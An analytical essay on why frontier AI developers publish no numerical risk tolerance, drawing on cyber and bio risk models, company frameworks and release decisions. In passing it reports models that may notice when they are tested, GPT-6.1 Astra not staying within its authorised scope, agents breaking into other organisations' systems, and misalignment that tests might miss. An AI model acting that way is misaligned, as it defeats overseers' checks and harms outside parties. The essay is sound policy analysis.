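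The uncertainty is large at every step. The $68 billion scales with an estimate of global cybercrime damage that could be five times too high or half the true figure, so the added harm could be anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. Safeguards would then have to prevent between about 93% and 99.3% of it to keep the total under $1 billion. About 73% of the central estimate comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defenders may also benefit from AI, which the model leaves out. If defenders cancelled out that entire share, about $18 billion would remain. The multipliers for safeguards are the researchers' assumptions, and the final estimate has no range that combines the uncertainty in each input. The researchers also compare yearly totals with the $1 billion figure, which California's law applies to a single incident, and most of their total comes from many small crimes that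 would never reach it.

It is fairly clear that, under the model's assumptions, ordinary public access would cause more than $1 billion in damage a year across the whole range of estimates. A company with a $1 billion tolerance would therefore know that offering such access breached its limit. Whether access for vetted customers would meet the limit depends on which figures one uses, so that question would stay open until better data arrived.

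Risk modeling is less developed for biology. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection, and multiply the chances of completing each one. This limits how much AI can raise the overall chance of success by helping with any single stage. If novices complete the planning stage half the time, even a perfect adviser can at most double their overall chance by helping with planning alone. To raise it fivefold, AI would have to help with stages that novices, taken together, complete no more than 20% of the time. Existing tests mostly measure planning and part of one later stage, while the practical stages with the gravest consequences have no agreed tests. The researchers give no figures for the number of attackers or the deaths per attack, so nobody could use their risk model to work out what a company's threshold permits.

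Better data would come mostly from outside the frameworks. Anterola and colleagues suggest that incident reports required by the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 could improve estimates of attack rates. They also want independent audits of safeguards to measure how often people get past identity checks, disable or evade monitoring, take over legitimate accounts or steal a model's weights. Some of those measurements may not be publicly available.

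## Why developers rarely state a tolerance and what their decisions show

Missing data cannot fully explain why companies publish no risk tolerance. Advisers to the US nuclear regulator proposed risk limits in 1980, when estimates of the risk were still poor. Stelling and colleagues found no numerical tolerance in any framework in December 2025, and no developer appears to have published one in the year since.

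Developers have partly explained why they rarely state a risk tolerance, usually while defending a broader reluctance to make fixed commitments. Outsiders have inferred other reasons from what the companies do. Developers' explanations show which arguments they will defend in public, but may omit less flattering motives. Outsiders may correctly identify motives that nobody has admitted, though their evidence is usually indirect.

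### What the 2026 documents contain

OpenAI has come closest to describing how it would apply a tolerance. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on 28 May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law, while its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Under the new framework, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, allows for safety margins, and withholds a model if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels". It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what conditions might change that judgement. Each of these steps requires a level of acceptable risk, but OpenAI does not give one. Its figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident define only severity.

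The Preparedness Framework makes OpenAI's leadership responsible for accepting any residual risk, but does not state what would lead them to refuse it.

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 (2026), in force from 24 February, replaced this commitment with a table. For each capability threshold, the table lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic hopes to meet the industry standard but does not promise to do so alone.

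Anthropic now also has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that describes the risk remaining after safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. If comparisons with rivals' models are a major part of the decision to go ahead, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board.

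Later revisions made some thresholds more exact without adding a limit on risk. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, a model crosses the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons if it could substitute for scarce world-leading specialists. A model or trend crosses the threshold for automated AI research if, among other possibilities, Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate and could plausibly attribute much of the increase to automation.

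### Reasons the developers give

Developers often say that risk is hard to measure. The Frontier Model Forum notes that nuclear engineers can work from records of component failures, while AI developers' estimates are mostly qualitative and the few numbers they have often come from consulting experts. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a risk threshold, or which safeguards would then be enough. The most direct example is Google DeepMind, which declines to set acceptance criteria for misaligned models because its thresholds are exploratory.

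This difficulty affects checking a limit more than setting one. OpenAI also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, yet it estimates the probability of losing control and promises to keep that risk at an acceptable level. Either OpenAI has some working standard for a risk it measures badly, in which case Google DeepMind could have one too, or its promise commits it to little.

Anthropic explains competition more fully than its other reasons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's first policy, which required it to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to follow its safety procedures. In version 3.0, Anthropic argues that society should care about the combined risk from all developers. It says that if a careful company stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers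 with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

The Frontier Model Forum objects to fixed baselines because of the same worry. It doubts that any company could maintain one without industry-wide or international standards. Google has similarly written that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones, because some safeguards have much less social value unless they are widely used.

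These statements are strong evidence that competition discourages binding limits, but they do not explain why there is not even a non-binding one. Anthropic's table already has a column of recommendations that the company does not promise to follow, and Anthropic could have put a number there without hurting its competitive position. For example, it could have written that every developer should keep the yearly chance of a catastrophe from its models below 1 in 10,000, and that Anthropic would observe this limit only if its main rivals did. Instead, it asked for "a strong argument" and gave no figure.

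Anthropic has already made conditional commitments of this kind in words. If it has a clear lead in highly capable models, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development until it has one or loses the lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such arguments, it will reduce risk at least as much as they do. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, but a number for "contained" would at least define what these arguments must show.

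GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes another justification, that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a high threshold. The declaration would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, but withholding it could have given the public a misleading picture of the risk. A binding risk limit would create a similar incentive to produce low estimates, as Koessler and colleagues warned, because an estimate of 0.12% could stop a release that an estimate of 0.09% would permit.

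Events since then offer some support. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In November, under the looser policy, it declared the redefined threshold met. This declaration may have been easier to make because the looser policy had removed its consequences. However, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and outside reviewers had just disputed its position, so it had other reasons to be candid.

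The last reason is that companies should not choose a risk tolerance alone. The Frontier Model Forum says that deciding how much frontier AI risk is acceptable requires public debate and appropriate governance, though developers can be transparent about their own thresholds and decisions. Anthropic likewise thinks that third parties should ultimately judge whether each developer's safety argument is adequate. Kasirzadeh also criticizes companies that choose their own figures. But this is a weak explanation for not stating a tolerance because, as Koessler and colleagues observed, companies already choose one whenever they release a model.

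### Reasons outsiders infer

Critics think companies want to keep their discretion. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says flexibility is the fundamental design principle of version 3.0. By his account, Anthropic promises a good argument for safety but decides what counts as one, no step in the policy can block a release, and the company names no red lines. He thinks a developer can always find an argument to convince itself if the release matters enough.

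Anthropic concedes part of this. It says its approach leaves developers flexibility in how they evaluate risk and achieve safety, and that listing specific controls for future models had proved too rigid. thezvi reports in an earlier post under the same title that Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who advocated the change, thinks the previous strategy of specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. So the wish for discretion is partly a stated reason, and there is good evidence for it.

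Wanting flexibility over safeguards is a reason to state a risk tolerance, because a limit on risk leaves the choice of safeguards open, as Koessler and colleagues pointed out. A company that states a limit gives up only the freedom to decide later how much risk to accept, so if companies withhold one to keep their discretion, that is the freedom they want to keep.

Past promises may also have made companies cautious about stating a tolerance. A commenter under Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Some outsiders felt betrayed when the commitment disappeared. A published numerical tolerance would be another promise the company might have to break publicly.

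Legal exposure is a plausible reason developers rarely state a tolerance, but the evidence is only indirect. California can fine a company for violating its own framework, which gives companies a motive to make few commitments that a court could test. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now keep their legal compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. OpenAI explains that the two may use different definitions of catastrophic risk, and Anthropic's policy leaves definitions such as California's to separate documents. In thezvi, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's compliance document is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company.

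Separate documents may simply prevent confusion, because laws define catastrophe differently from one another and from the companies. California's maximum fine of $1 million is also small for companies of this size. Investor lawsuits could cost more, at least for a publicly traded company, but no developer has said that it left a tolerance out of its framework because of legal advice.

The law can also push companies to disclose more. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* compares what four developers published between 2023 and 2026. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a serious risk in 2023, dropped it in April 2025, and restored much of it in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in the document it wrote for regulators. The essay infers that companies' self-chosen frameworks tend to keep risks that are measurable, severe, easy to audit and possible to address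 without losing much ground to competitors. A risk tolerance probably fits this pattern poorly, because it is hard to measure against and hard to audit, and meeting it could delay a release. The persuasion example suggests that companies would state a tolerance if regulators required one.

Fear of the public's reaction has the weakest support. A limit such as "1 in 1,000 per year" would be easy to put in a headline, and the earlier comparison with HSE's limit suggests that it would look bad beside other industries. Anthropic's disclosures have drawn fierce criticism even without a number. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning the company's pursuit of AI that can improve itself, signed by Steven Pinker and a co-founder of xAI, among others.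 Companies might fear this kind of criticism, but it isn't evidence that fear kept any of them from publishing a limit.

The next table grades how well the evidence supports each reason as an explanation for the missing tolerances.

| Reason | Where it comes from | Evidence | What it fails to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immature measurement | Stated by several developers | Strong | Why companies that estimate risk publish no provisional limit |
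| Competition | Stated by several developers | Strong for binding limits | Why nobody publishes a non-binding or conditional limit |
| A limit encourages low estimates | Stated by Anthropic about thresholds | Moderate | Why a limit without automatic consequences is also missing |
| Society should decide | Stated by the Frontier Model Forum and Anthropic | Weak | Why companies do not say what they accept in the meantime |
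| Discretion | Inferred, and partly conceded by Anthropic | Moderate to strong | Little, since any limit reduces discretion |
| Legal exposure | Inferred | Indirect | Why tolerances were missing before the laws took effect |
| Public reaction | Inferred | Weak | Why executives give alarming estimates in public |

### Alarming forecasts and silent policies

People at these companies do give probabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 25% as recently as September 2025, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, although he said he hated the term "p(doom)". Evan Hubinger estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, or roughly 1% a year if the risk is spread evenly. That is about 50 times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people at an industrial site.

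These figures are forecasts, not tolerances, but they weaken the excuse that nobody can put a number on such risks. An executive could reply that a personal guess doesn't commit the company to anything, whereas a limit in a framework would. If so, the reasons for not stating a tolerance are again discretion and legal exposure.

Amodei's willingness to continue does not show that he would accept a 25% risk either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he writes that Anthropic's founders expected the company to reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without it. If he thought the chance of catastrophe was 25% with Anthropic and 26% without it, he would believe that continuing lowered the risk by one percentage point. He could reason the same way if the figures were 60% and 61%. This argument justifies continuing at any level of total risk, as long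 as Anthropic lowers it, so his decision to continue does not reveal how much total risk he would accept.

He does name one condition for stopping. He believes that AI can be built safely, and writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is a qualitative limit, but it concerns a belief about the technology, and he doesn't specify how safe the technology must be. He also objects to imagining AI as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, since developers' choices change the risk. That is a good argument against treating a forecast as inevitable, but not against setting a limit, because a limit is most useful when a company's choices determine whether it meets it.

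Anthropic's share prospectus is blunter about risk than its policy. *‘Catastrophic or existential risks to humanity’*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, says the prospectus warns of those risks. Risk factors take up roughly 80 of its 261 main pages, compared with 48 pages describing the business. SpaceX, which owns xAI, used about 38 of 277 pages for risk factors. Anthropic also told investors that its models may notice when it is testing them, which significantly limits its ability to assess their safety, and that continuous releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier".

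The contrast has a simple legal explanation. Investors can sue a company that conceals a serious danger, so companies have reason to list many risks in a prospectus. They do not have to promise that a danger will stay below some level, and such a promise would give investors another ground for suing. Anthropic's prospectus therefore states that the company considers catastrophe possible and that its revenue depends on frequent releases, but not when the risk of catastrophe would outweigh the need for revenue.

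### What a single decision can reveal

If companies do not state a tolerance, outsiders might try to infer it from their decisions. In the simplest case, a company releases a model if its estimated residual risk is at or below the company's tolerance, and otherwise holds it back. A release at an estimated risk of 0.2% a year then shows only that the tolerance is at least 0.2%, and it could be 20%. If the company later held back a model with an estimated risk of 1%, outsiders could conclude that the tolerance lay between 0.2% and 1%.

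That inference works only if the company publishes both estimates, applies the same limit both times, faces the same kind of harm, and bases both decisions on risk. The limit may also depend on the benefits. Suppose a company accepts a 0.1% risk for a model that helps a million patients and a 0.3% risk for one that helps three million. The risk it accepts rises in proportion to the benefit, with no fixed maximum. Under its current policy, Anthropic considers whether the benefits justify the risks, so it may have no single tolerance to disclose.

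#### Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5

Alignment risk is the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5, and released both. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026, ten days after Amodei first called for the industry to slow down.

The two ratings suggest that Anthropic would accept at least a "low" risk. They do not show that its standards slipped, because a "low" risk may always have been acceptable. The rating could also have risen because Anthropic became less confident in its tests, even if the model's behaviour had not changed. If Anthropic had stated a tolerance of, say, 1 in 10,000 a year and published a numerical risk estimate for each model, outsiders could have checked whether Opus 5.5 was within the limit and by how much. They could also have asked what Anthropic would do with a model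 rated "moderate".

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows how widely such words can be interpreted. Anthropic argues that severe misalignment throughout a model, of a kind its tests had missed, is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. If a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 0.1% to 5% and "somewhat likely" to mean 55% to 75%, the chance that the problem exists and the safeguards would fail to contain it is between 0.025% (0.1% × 25%) and 2.25% (5% × 45%), a 90-fold difference. The chance of an actual catastrophe would be lower, because the model would also have to attempt one and be capable of it. Anthropic makes separate claims about those steps, also in words. Anthropic says on its website that Risk Reports "quantify risk", but these claims do not.

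#### Anthropic's research threshold and its delay

The declaration about automated AI research shows how outside review works without a stated tolerance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saying that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold already looked crossed to her.

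Five days after METR's review, Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, having previously said that it "may imminently meet" it (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based the new statement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a model and the other the company's direction.

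METR and Anthropic could argue about the threshold because it was defined, in part as a doubling of the rate of progress. They agreed that the risk was "low", but METR had no published limit to compare it with. If Anthropic had stated a tolerance, METR could have asked whether the risk was low enough by the company's own standard, and whether it would remain so if progress kept accelerating. Readers would still have had to trust METR on some points. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company's extensive redactions make METR's work harder to check. He considered them justified because the details were commercially sensitive and could help others to speed up.

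Anthropic then postponed pre-training its next frontier model. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of building a model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and reassigned more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this and that the company had raised the standards it required before training.

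The delay undermines the strongest version of the competition argument, since Anthropic slowed down without any agreement that its rivals would do the same. Six weeks is a substantial delay when leading American developers are often only months apart, though it is far shorter than an open-ended pause. Competition may still explain why Anthropic prefers to choose its delays rather than commit to them in advance. It is unclear whether Anthropic became less willing to accept risk, or kept the same standard and concluded that its next model was more dangerous. With a stated tolerance, readers could have seen whether the limit or the risk estimate had changed.

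#### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyberattacks, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The highest cyber tier in OpenAI's governance framework describes a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected customers within days. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have access to its full cyber abilities.

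Under its own rules, OpenAI must have judged the remaining risk acceptable. The decision shows that the company will release a model at its highest level of cyber ability if the restrictions seem strong enough, but not how strong they had to be. Suppose OpenAI had promised to keep the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack below 0.1%, and had estimated the chance at 0.08% from the restricted public version and 0.05% from the testers' version. Each version would meet the limit, but the two together would exceed it. Outsiders could have asked whether OpenAI applied the limit to each version or to both combined, how it arrived at the estimates, and whether it would restrict access further if the testers' accounts proved easy to steal.

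OpenAI made the opposite decision on the next version. In September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Astra's Critical rating concerned what people might do with the model, while the problem with GPT-6.1 was what the model might do by itself. A company could reasonably accept different levels of these risks, so we cannot conclude from the two decisions that OpenAI's tolerance lies somewhere between the risks of the two models. OpenAI may also have had reasons besides the size of the risk, such as scrutiny after earlier incidents in which its agents broke into other organisations' systems, or doubts that customers would want a model that exceeded its instructions.

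OpenAI has launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a Techkoll headline from 17 November. The company may have fixed the problem, found safeguards that contained it, or decided to accept more of the risk than it had in September. Outsiders could have told which of these had happened if OpenAI had published a limit on the chance that a model causes severe harm by acting outside its authorised scope, and an estimate of that chance for each version.
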